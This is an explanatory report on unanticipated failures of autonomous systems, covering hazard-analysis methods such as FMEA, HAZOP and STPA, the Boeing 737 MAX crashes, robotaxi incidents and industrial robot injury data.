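# Unanticipated failures of autonomous systems in transport, industry and weapons

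## What counts as an unanticipated failure

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, performs a task without a person approving each action. Examples include warehouse robots that carry shelves to packers, driverless taxis and trains, aircraft autopilots, and missiles that select their own targets after launch. Before such a system goes into use, its designers carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways it could cause harm, and build safeguards against what they find. An unanticipated failure is a harmful or hazardous behaviour that the designers left out of that analysis, dismissed, or wrongly believed they had fixed.

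A regulator who approves a machine on the strength of its hazard analysis is trusting that the analysis lists nearly every way the machine can fail. If a failure is not on the list, any safeguard against it exists only by luck. Measuring how often such lists fall short requires defining "unanticipated" and deciding what to divide the number of unanticipated failures by.

### Basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
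|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | A distinct way in which a system can behave wrongly, as opposed to one occurrence of it | The robot brakes hard on glossy floors; ten such stops are ten failures and one failure mode |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A heavy shelf moving through an aisle where people walk |
| Accident | A harmful event that nobody intended | The robot runs over a packer's foot |
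| Exposure | The amount of use over which someone counts failures | 50,000 robot-hours in a year |
| Accident rate | Accidents divided by exposure | 2 accidents in 50,000 robot-hours, or 4 per 100,000 |
| Operating limits | The places and conditions for which a system has approval (in driving, the "operational design domain") | Dry, level floors above 5 °C |
| Common-cause failure | One fault that makes many copies or redundant parts fail together | A bad map update sends all sixty robots into a closed aisle on the same morning |

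Most of these are uncontroversial, but "hazard" is not. The plain definition, "potential source of harm", matches ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) traces how two road-vehicle standards narrow it. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics and requires a hazard to come from malfunctioning behaviour. ISO 21448 deals with cars that behave dangerously without such faults. ISO (2022) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. This can happen without any component breaking if the perception software is not accurate enough.

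"Failure" also needs a broader definition. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses the word to mean that a system no longer performs its intended function. But a robot built to a bad specification can perform its intended function and still hurt someone. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023), a NASA study, acknowledges that one could argue the software did exactly what its programmers had written in every case in its dataset. "Failure" therefore has to include behaviour that met the specification but was still wrong.

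Accidents are a narrower category than failures, since many failures hurt nobody, and how much narrower depends on what counts as harm. The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reserves "accident" for unintended harm to humans in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). The US Department of the Air Force includes damage to equipment, property and the environment among the possible results of a hazard. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes 74 reports by the San Francisco fire department of robotaxis interfering with its work, often by stopping in the way. None was definitively shown to have harmed a person, so none would count as an accident under UNIDIR's definition, but the interference was still a failure.

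A pilot is supposed to keep an aircraft within its operating limits, for example by staying out of extreme weather. A driverless car has to recognise the limits of its approved conditions by itself and, as Koopman and Widen point out, respond safely when something suddenly pushes it outside them. A failure outside the limits therefore does not prove that the designers could not have anticipated it. They may have anticipated the conditions but given the machine no means of avoiding them.

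### Four grades of surprise

Designers can fail to anticipate something in different ways. The following scale is this report's own and does not come from any standard. All four examples are invented.

1. Never conceived. Forty robots queue on a steel mezzanine, their small steering corrections fall into step, and the floor sways until boxes drop onto a packer. Nobody on the design team had connected route planning with floor vibration.
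2. Foreseeable but not looked for. The robot fails to detect a packer who is crouching to pick up a label. The team had tested it only with people standing up, and an hour spent watching a real shift would have exposed the gap.
3. Conceived but dismissed as too unlikely or harmless. The hazard analysis has a line for low sun blinding both cameras at once, with the estimate "once in fifty years". It happens in the first October.
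4. Known and wrongly believed fixed. An early robot rolled down a ramp when it lost power. The maker's update applies the brake, but only while the battery holds a tenth of its charge, and a nearly empty robot rolls down the ramp again.

Many failures fall outside the scale. If the designers expect the robot to drop one box in 10,000 lifts and fence off the area underneath, they have anticipated the drops that occur at that rate. If it drops one in 100, they anticipated the failure mode but badly underestimated its frequency, so the failure counts as dismissed. Deliberate design choices are harder to classify. Koopman and Widen mention a recall of a driving system whose makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The hazard was dismissed if the makers considered it and judged it negligible, but anticipated if they understood the danger and accepted it.

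The grades matter because each calls for a different remedy. Watching more shifts would have revealed the problem with the crouching packer, but it would not have prevented the failure on the ramp. For that, the maker needed to test its repair with a drained battery.

### Known unknowns and the four areas of ISO 21448

The best-known terms for this distinction come from Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, who spoke in 2002 of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. A known unknown is a gap that people are aware of. If a team has written that it never tried its robot on ice, for example, a fall on ice would be no surprise. An unknown unknown is a gap that nobody is aware of, such as a team's failure to consider that a mezzanine might sway.

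In a column for Aerospace America, Amanda Simpson, a former head of research and technology at Airbus Americas, discusses a fourth category, unknown knowns, which is knowledge that exists inside an organisation without anyone consciously recognising it. Her two examples suggest that the category is too broad to use for counting failures, because it includes both information that people dismissed and a problem that nobody looked for. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, people had concerns about launching in the cold, and others discarded the information. The Mars Climate Orbiter failed to reach orbit because everyone overlooked a unit conversion, each team assuming that the others used the same units.

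Risk research offers a closer match. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, divides surprising extreme events ("black swans") into unknown unknowns, unknown knowns (which other people know about but we do not), and events we do not believe will occur because we judge their probability negligible. These correspond to the first three grades. Aven's list leaves out failed repairs, a serious omission for machines that receive software updates throughout their working lives.

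Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, argue that "black swan" should refer only to unknown unknowns, because Aven's wider usage can lead to bad risk management. Their objection also applies to the four grades, because a single total that includes both the mezzanine and the ramp lets a maker pass off carelessness as bad luck. Counting only unknown unknowns would be worse, since it would leave out the three grades of failure that better work could have prevented. The sensible course is to report all four grades separately.

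ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios instead of failures, according to whether the developers know of the scenario and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard, divides them into four areas: known harmless scenarios (Area 1), known hazardous ones (Area 2), unknown hazardous ones (Area 3) and unknown harmless ones (Area 4). Developers evaluate the risk in Area 2 explicitly. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that they cannot do this for Area 3, and must instead demonstrate by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard contains no number or probability of hazardous scenarios, only 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

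The mezzanine and the crouching packer both belong in Area 3. The remaining grades fit the four areas less well. A scenario that analysts dismiss as too unlikely stays in Area 2, where someone may look at it again. One that they dismiss as harmless or believe they have fixed goes into Area 1 and looks safe on paper. The areas allow for gaps in developers' knowledge but not for their mistaken beliefs. ISO acknowledges that a shortcoming can be "known or unknown at a given point in the system lifecycle", and the 2022 edition added a clause on the period after release, when a bad repair would come to light.

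ISO also excludes cybersecurity threats from the standard, and a separate standard covers attacks on cars. The four areas therefore do not cover deliberate attempts to make the machine fail, which weapons normally face.

### Three questions in one

The frequency of unanticipated failures can mean three things. It can be the fraction of all accidents that the designers failed to anticipate, or the number of unanticipated accidents per hour, mile or firing. It can also be the rate at which failure modes appear that nobody has yet seen in that system.

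People who use information about failures need different measures. ISO's example of an acceptance criterion is a rate, one accident per a given number of kilometres, though it covers accidents of every kind. According to Koopman and Widen, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA looks for a defect behind a pattern of losses and has not historically weighed whether a vehicle is safer on balance, so it is concerned with failure modes. A collection of incidents like Prokop's can provide only a share of incidents, not a rate, because it does not count flights without incidents.

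The three can move in opposite directions. Take an invented fleet of warehouse robots in its first and third years:

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (robot-hours) | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| All accidents | 20 | 16 |
| Unanticipated accidents | 4 | 8 |
| Unanticipated share of accidents | 20% | 50% |
| Unanticipated accidents per 100,000 robot-hours | 4 | 2 |
| New failure modes | 4 | 3 |
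| New failure modes per 100,000 robot-hours | 4 | 0.75 |

Unanticipated accidents rose from a fifth to a half of all accidents, even though their rate fell from 4 to 2 per 100,000 robot-hours. Their share rises whenever the rate of anticipated accidents falls proportionally faster than theirs. Here the anticipated rate fell from 16 to 2 because the engineers worked through the problems on their list. A rising share of surprises is to be expected in a fleet whose makers are good at fixing known problems, and is not by itself evidence that the machines are becoming less predictable.

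A critic could still truthfully report that unanticipated accidents doubled from four to eight. Comparing the rates is fair only if the robots met roughly the same mix of situations (their operational profile) in both years.

Common causes explain why the bottom rows differ from the ones above them. Suppose that a single faulty update produced six of the eight unanticipated accidents in Year 3, all on one morning. Those six are one failure mode, and anyone who treats them as independent evidence will misjudge how many more faults remain. Prokop notes that when redundant computers run the same program, one error can affect all of them at once. Outside infrastructure can also cause simultaneous failures. Koopman and Widen cite a mass stranding of robotaxis that people attributed to a phone network overloaded by a nearby concert.

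### Hindsight and who does the judging

Each of these numbers depends on a judgment, usually made after the accident, about what the designers knew or should have known. Such judgments are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, observe that even Challenger and Chernobyl can look predictable and preventable in retrospect. They add that people sometimes do ignore known risks, so the impression that a failure was obvious is sometimes correct. That impression feels the same whether or not it is correct. An engineer who hears about the swaying mezzanine will think at once of soldiers breaking step on a bridge and wonder how the team could have missed the problem, but the comparison comes easily only to someone who already knows that the floor swayed.

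This moves accidents from "never conceived" to "not looked for". Prokop tries to separate the two with an explicit test, "Could/should it have been reasonably known?", applied within reasonable project constraints. She calls the resulting category highly subjective and acknowledges that someone with infinite resources could have found everything. In the August 2023 edition of her dataset, 20% of the 47 incidents are classed as unknown unknowns. A slightly stricter reading of "reasonably" could easily reclassify two incidents, which would change that figure by about four percentage points.

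Companies, by contrast, have a commercial interest in calling failures unforeseeable. Koopman and Widen recount a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit the pedestrian, stopped, lost track of the person and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath. The company tried to portray this as an unforeseeable event, in effect claiming that it was "never conceived". Koopman and Widen reply that a vehicle that has just struck someone should not move until it has established where that person is. They were also writing after the crash, but their argument is stronger because a designer could have written this rule without imagining the strange sequence that led up to the collision.

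There is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out. The best protection is a copy of the hazard analysis as it stood on the day of release, which lets investigators check directly whether the designers had listed a failure and dismissed it, or recorded a repair. If the failure is missing, the document does not show whether the designers could have thought of it. Investigators have to judge that by what a reasonable team would have done, and where they disagree it is safer to merge the first two grades into one, "absent from the analysis". A researcher who has only a public summary of the accident has to infer what the designers had anticipated from an account of how things went wrong.

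## How hazard analysis works and what it misses

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015) that industry uses over 100 safety analysis techniques, but that analysts regularly apply only a few. Four techniques account for most of the analysis in the safety files of an autonomous system. Analysts use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees to look for parts that break, HAZOP to look for a process that drifts from its intended state, and STPA to look for commands that are wrong in the circumstances. The hazards they find depend heavily on which technique they start with.

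### FMEA and fault trees

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts of a system. Analysts divide the design into blocks and list the ways each block can fail. For each failure mode they record its causes and its effect on the rest of the system, then score it for severity, frequency and the chance of detection. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, which helps them decide what to fix first. For the automatic doors of a train, one row of the table might read "door sensor sticks at 'closed'", with the effect that the train can leave with a door open. Because the analysts take one part at a time, the table has no obvious row for a hazard that needs two simultaneous failures, or no failure at all.

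Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile, works in the opposite direction. Analysts begin with a known hazard, such as a train leaving with a door open, and work down through the events that could cause it, joining them with AND and OR gates until they reach events too basic to break down further. This produces a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the hazard. One such set would be a bag caught in the door and a sensor stuck at "closed".

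Analysts who have probabilities for a fault tree's basic events can multiply them at each AND gate, but the result is correct only if the events are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a door has two sensors and each wrongly reports "closed" on one departure in 100,000. If they fail independently, both will be wrong on one departure in 10 billion. If one in every hundred of those faults has a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice or a shared software error, both will be wrong on about one departure in 10 million, a thousand times as often. A fault tree also has to start from a known hazard, so it cannot identify hazards that nobody has thought of.

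Leveson argues in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that both techniques suit hardware that wears out at random and are not very effective against design errors, the only kind of error that software has. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference computers, one as a backup. On its first flight in 1996, both received the same unexpected input value and shut down, as their designers had intended for a random hardware fault. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence.

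### HAZOP

The chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team of engineers from different disciplines goes through a plant's piping diagram one section at a time. For each section, they combine guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure, and discuss how each deviation could arise and what would follow. "Reverse flow" in a methanol feed line, for example, might lead them to add a liquid trap so that vapour cannot blow back into the feed tank. They produce a table of deviations, causes and consequences, and a list of actions, each assigned to a named person.

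The guide words are only prompts, so the quality of the result depends on the people using them. Primatech, a process-safety company, warns that teams who pick deviations by rote from a standard set will probably miss important ones. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, say the work is so tiring that they recommend half-day sessions, and they name human error and organisational failure as long-standing weak points. The team may also miss hazards that don't appear on the drawing it works from.

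### STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) since 2004. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which need not involve a broken part. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram showing which people and components give commands, which receive them, and what feedback they send back. For each command, they consider whether it would be dangerous to withhold it, give it in the wrong circumstances, give it too early or too late, or hold it for the wrong length of time. They then work out how each dangerous case could arise, including without any malfunction.

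Commanding the train doors to open is unsafe while the train is moving, and withholding that command is unsafe when the carriage is on fire. These two entries conflict when there is a fire in a moving train, which leaves it unclear what the controller should do. An FMEA does not include this case because nothing in the door system has failed.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably of this kind. The sensors in its legs typically gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded. Engineers understood this, but the software requirements did not describe it. Leveson reports that the software is believed to have treated the signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground, after which the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second. "Engine shut-down given too early" is an obvious entry in an STPA table, though perhaps only in hindsight.

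STPA gives no probabilities, so a regulator who wants an accident rate has to get it elsewhere. If the analysts leave a controller out of their diagram, the analysis will list no unsafe commands for it.

### How much the methods find

Measuring how complete a hazard analysis is requires knowing which hazards it missed. Researchers have looked for these by comparing the analysis with later experience, real accidents or the results of another method.

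In *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982) followed a methanol unit at a Danish chemical firm from design to commissioning. They applied several methods in turn and counted about 200 significant sources of hazard that analysts could have identified from the diagrams.

| Method, in order of use | Effort (person-hours) | Cumulative share of hazards found |
|---|---|---|
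| HAZOP | 15 in meetings, 10 at desks | 35% |
| Action error analysis (what happens if an operator does each step too early, too late, on the wrong object and so on) | 45 | 99% |
| Hazard tree (a checklist built from some 2,000 accident reports) | 1 to 1.5 | 99.5% |
| Safety officer's checks | 24 | 100% |

The team carried out the HAZOP before anyone had written the operating procedures, which helps explain the 35%. Many of the hazards it missed involved a valve that an operator opened by mistake or forgot to close, and the team had little chance of identifying these without the procedures. The figures also don't show that action error analysis would have found 64% on its own, since it came second and took far more time.

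About 20 further hazards were found only during commissioning, which lowers the share found by the paper analyses to about 90%. That figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that no hazards remained to be found in a plant that had barely started running. If ten years of operation had revealed another 40, the share would have been 77%.

When the team first analysed the distillation equipment, as part of a larger design, they recorded 9 potential disturbances and made 2 modifications. The second time, they used a printed checklist of common causes, and recorded 19 disturbances and made 12 modifications. The checklist accounts for only part of the increase, because the team had also learned from the first analysis.

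A long list of hazards is of little use if most of them are wrong or insignificant. About 90% of the hazards that Taylor and colleagues identified still looked significant once the plant was built. By contrast, Pasman and Rogers cite an early attempt to automate HAZOP in which reviewers judged only 10–30% of the computer's scenarios correct and useful.

In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a databank. They judged which contributing factors HAZOP, action error analysis, FMEA and a fourth method based on management oversight would have identified. The overall share was 55%, with 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the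 process were the hardest to identify.

Two factors bias the 55% figure in opposite directions. The evaluators knew what each analysis was supposed to find, which made it easier to believe that a competent team would have found it. But the incidents that happen are disproportionately those that existing precautions failed to stop, so the sample is harder than a random selection of hazards would be. The ranking is more trustworthy than the total, and it is consistent with the complaint that these methods are better at finding equipment failures than failures involving people.

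Suokas tested HAZOP against real accidents, other methods and independent analyses of the same object. In his dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), he attributed many omissions to analysts searching more by rules of thumb than by an algorithm.

Most comparisons involving STPA favour it. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly assigned 21 students to three groups to analyse the software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced more distinct safety requirements than FMEA or fault trees, a statistically significant difference, but inexperienced analysts needed more time to use it. A count of requirements does not show how many of them would have prevented an accident. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a case study in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft wheel brake and found software, human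 and operational hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted. Leveson invented STPA, so independent replication would be stronger evidence.

Some practitioners think the problem is how companies use the older methods. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, claims that a well-run study finds nearly all major accident scenarios, and that studies usually miss scenarios because the client declined to cover start-up, shutdown and online maintenance. It offers no data for this claim and has a commercial interest in it, though the Danish results are consistent with its point about omitted procedures. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) are more pessimistic, calling hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment.

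### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX included the failure that later destroyed two aircraft. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed its handling when the nose was high relative to the oncoming air (a high "angle of attack"). Boeing added a software function, MCAS, that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The original version could move the tail by 0.6 degrees and activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees and no longer required a high g-force. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

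According to the Indonesian investigators' final report (2019), Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic trim software, in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it within seconds. A "major" rating did not require the more rigorous failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis that a worse rating would have required. The investigators concluded that a more severe rating should have ruled out reliance on a single sensor.

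Boeing used a simulator to test the assumption about pilots. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the tests reproduced the tail's movement but not the faulty sensor that might cause it. A faulty sensor also sets off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The test pilots therefore had only one problem to diagnose instead of the several that a crew in flight would face at once.

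On 29 October 2018 the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain trimmed it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed again. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The previous day, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and survived by switching off the electric trim.

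Boeing and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, then reminded airlines of that procedure. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the cut-out switches but could not turn the tail back by hand, probably because of the aerodynamic load at their speed. The electric trim came back on, MCAS activated again, and the crash killed 157 people.

The Lion Air crash belongs in the third grade, conceived but dismissed, because Boeing had assessed the failure and underrated it. A US House of Representatives committee (2020) found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor, and that a test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator had found the outcome catastrophic. The third grade fits better than the second, foreseeable but not looked for, even though the assessment omitted the combination of alarms. That omission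 resulted from the dismissal, because the "major" rating had made it optional to trace one bad sensor through to all its effects, which is the purpose of an FMEA.

The Ethiopian crash is closer to the fourth grade, a known failure with an inadequate repair, though it is not a pure case. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that an unmodified fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, so it knew that a software change was still necessary. It mistakenly thought that a reminder to pilots would be enough until the software was changed.

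### Why the gaps remain

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in some systems because their parts interact in ways that nobody planned and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. He called these properties interactive complexity and tight coupling. Extra safety devices can increase the risk because they add more interactions. Leveson applies the argument to software, which lets engineers build systems whose interactions they cannot fully anticipate.

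Critics reply that nobody has a good way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes the theory hard to test. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, objected in 1999 that it covers only a very small class of accidents, and Perrow did not count Bhopal or Challenger among them. The 737 MAX does not fit the theory neatly either. The alarms did interact in a confusing way, but the dependence on one sensor was simple enough that an engineer questioned it in an email.

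John Downer's *"737-Cabriolet"* (2011) attributes the problem to the limits of engineering knowledge. Every test and calculation simplifies the world, and engineers cannot know in advance which simplification will matter. He calls an accident "epistemic" when it happens because a belief that was reasonable at the time turns out to be false. His example is an old Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its roof over Hawaii in 1988. The designers had expected any tear in the skin to stay small, but many tiny fatigue cracks joined up. Such accidents can happen even in simple systems, and Downer expects more of them in novel designs, where engineers have less experience to correct mistaken beliefs.

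It is hard to decide what counts as "reasonable". US investigators blamed the Hawaiian accident on the airline's failure to find the damage during maintenance, which makes the accident seem much less like a result of the limits of human knowledge. A manufacturer can also use the theory to avoid blame, as the robotaxi company tried to do when its car dragged a pedestrian.

High-reliability researchers are more optimistic. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where people did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. They credited habits such as reporting small errors without fear of punishment and letting whoever knows most make the decision. On this view, good organisations find most hazards before those hazards cause harm.

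But the researchers chose organisations with good records, so their findings reveal little about how many others had the same habits and worse luck. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, searched the history of US nuclear forces for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a series of close calls in organisations with every reason to be careful, and efforts to play them down. The findings are also hard to transfer to design, because a carrier's crew practises daily on the ship it has, whereas a design team must write its hazard analysis before the machine has any operating history.

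The Danish distillation unit provides evidence for both sides. A thick scum in the residue stopped operators from filling drums as planned, and Taylor and colleagues thought that analysis could hardly have predicted it, which makes it the kind of surprise Downer describes. They had considered a frozen condenser and judged it not serious, but it froze more often than they expected. The most serious problem was that a single controller fault could open the kettle's bottom valve and release boiling methanol. The team had identified this months earlier, but they made only partial changes and wrote an ambiguous action sheet, so nobody finished the repair. A simple check in the last days of testing caught the problem.

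The valve, the condenser and MCAS were all failures of follow-through and judgement. Better organisations should find more hazards like these. The high-reliability school has the stronger argument here, but it has no convincing answer to the scum case. Nobody has shown what proportion of unanticipated failures are like the scum, and the completeness studies cannot settle this because their totals leave out hazards that nobody has found.

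### Learned components

Machine learning makes it harder to fill in the table. An engineer can divide a door controller into blocks with separate functions, but a neural network that recognises pedestrians has no separate block for noticing people who are crouching. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a set of questions to use instead, including whether a small change in the input produces a large change in the output, whether the system reports its own uncertainty, and whether performance declines gradually near the edge of its operating limits.

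Larwood and colleagues give the example of an imaginary AI adviser that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If its recommendation keeps changing, the controllers may learn to ignore it, or may accept it without understanding it. Analysts can use the method to trace a technical weakness to a hazard for aircraft, but the paper gives no evidence of how many hazards they find this way. Larwood and colleagues regard how to validate operating limits as an open research problem.

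*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) adapts STPA by adding the development process and the finer functions of the learned component to the control diagram. In its comparison, ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that the extended version found, but the extended version was more complex and took longer. The same people designed the new method and ran the comparison, but there is a plausible reason for the gain. If the diagram includes the collection of training data, the analysts have to consider what happens when someone collects the data badly.

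*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends STPA for the most capable AI models. Its evidence of practical benefit comes from a Google pilot on the reliability of an online service, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good return on the effort, but the judgment was made after the incidents and concerns more ordinary software. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) still makes the general case against HAZOP and fault trees, because she considers their assumptions about the causes of accidents no longer complete.

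None of these methods removes the main difficulty with learned components. Any competent team will include "fails to detect a pedestrian" in its analysis, but it cannot list the combinations of posture, clothing, light and background that will cause the failure. Without that list, the team cannot say how often the failure will happen or whether a repair has worked. It has to learn these things from tests and from use.

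## Incident records from factories and process plants

Since the 1960s, factories have used machines that work without a person approving each movement. Their accident records show only indirectly which failures hazard analysis missed, because most of the people who compiled them wanted to count injuries or teach lessons and did not check what the designers had expected.

### Thirty-four control-system failures

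The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, came closest to checking. Its *Out of control* (2003) analyses 34 incidents in which a control system failed. It describes 12 at length, including a fatal crushing, gas releases, an acid spill and a drilling rig that began to list, and summarises the other 22. HSE traced the primary cause of each incident to a stage in the system's life. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in FM Link's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004).

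| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

A specification is inadequate when the system does what its designers specified but they specified the wrong thing. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a plant that took its firefighting water from a supply with a low-pressure alarm. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm never sounded. The designers wanted to know whether water was available, but the instrument they specified measured pressure. An analyst who checked how each part could break would not have found this flaw.

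HSE concluded that a systematic approach would have anticipated most of the 34 failures, and it called the defects obvious. That would place most of them in the second of the four grades of surprise, foreseeable but not looked for. But HSE judged the failures in hindsight. It also wrote the booklet to raise awareness of why control systems fail, and incidents with clear lessons suit that purpose better than baffling ones. Both facts probably inflate the share that looks foreseeable.

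The percentages are also imprecise. Even if HSE had drawn the 34 incidents at random, which it did not, the true share for specification could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 61%. The stage at which a mistake arose also doesn't determine its grade. Engineers may write a bad specification because they never thought of a hazard or because they thought of it and dismissed it. When a machine was changed after commissioning, the original hazard analysis may have been sound for the machine as it was before the change.

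The analysis dates from 1995. HSE updated the references and some of the guidance for the 2003 edition but did not change the analysis, maintaining that its findings still applied. IPESearch's *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (2024), a trade notice for a webinar, calls the booklet one of the most cited publications on functional safety. However, the analysis is weak evidence about modern systems, because none of its incidents can involve the kind of machine learning now used to recognise people and objects.

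### Deaths and injuries from industrial robots

Robot accidents are more recent and more numerous, but harder to count. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US federal research body, says the frequency of robot injuries is hard to identify because they have no standard codes (quoted in Claims Journal, 2019). Researchers instead search written accident descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to check whether a robot was involved.

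In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths in 26 years. An earlier count by NIOSH, where Layne works, found 61 in a shorter period, 1992 to 2015. Layne notes that "robot" has no unambiguous definition, which probably explains much of the gap. If a change of method can lower the count by a third, small differences between years are very weak evidence of a real change in deaths.

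Three other datasets cover injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, by Sanders and colleagues, uses the severe-injury reports that employers send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. Employers under federal jurisdiction must tell OSHA within 24 hours about any work-related hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims, which include minor injuries. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) compiles South Korean government statistics and investigation reports.

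| Source | Place and years | Events counted | Stationary robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 | 7 |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | United States (federal OSHA), 2015–2022 | 77 accidents with severe injuries | 54 | 23 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 compensation claims | 937 | 64 (a further 75 unclear) |
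| Lee and colleagues | South Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents that injured operators | Not separated | Not separated |

Mobile robots account for 17% of the deaths, 30% of the severe-injury accidents and 6% of the Ohio claims. The severe-injury records cover the most recent period, so their higher share may reflect growing use of mobile robots, but the three sources also differ in the places they cover and in how severe an injury had to be to be included.

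A stationary robot can stand behind a fence, but a mobile one often shares the floor with people, so it has to detect them or they have to keep clear of it. A perception failure can therefore injure someone directly. The cases researchers describe are more mundane. Layne mentions a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again and crushed him. In an Ohio case, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch and the wheel ran over his hand.

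Most of the Ohio injuries were minor. About 85% of claims involved only medical treatment and no more than a week off work, and one involved a death. The "robot-related" category was also broad. About a fifth of the claims came from overexertion, which includes back strain from loading parts, and in 202 claims the robot had no power at the time. The number of claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards contributed, but the fall in claims cannot show this without data on how many robots were in use and how many hours people spent near them.

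The newest of these datasets ends in 2022. For 2025 and 2026 there are individual cases whose investigations or lawsuits are unresolved. In April 2025 a robot arm pinned Ronald Adams, a mechanic, against a conveyor at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan, and he died. Novosti's *Robot ubio radnika* summarises court documents obtained by the Detroit News. His widow's lawsuit alleges that someone had used a special key to bypass a safety interlock, which should stop the equipment when a person enters. A worker had reported two days before the death that the robotic system moved while in a trial mode. The machine's supplier replied that safe working procedures would have prevented the death.

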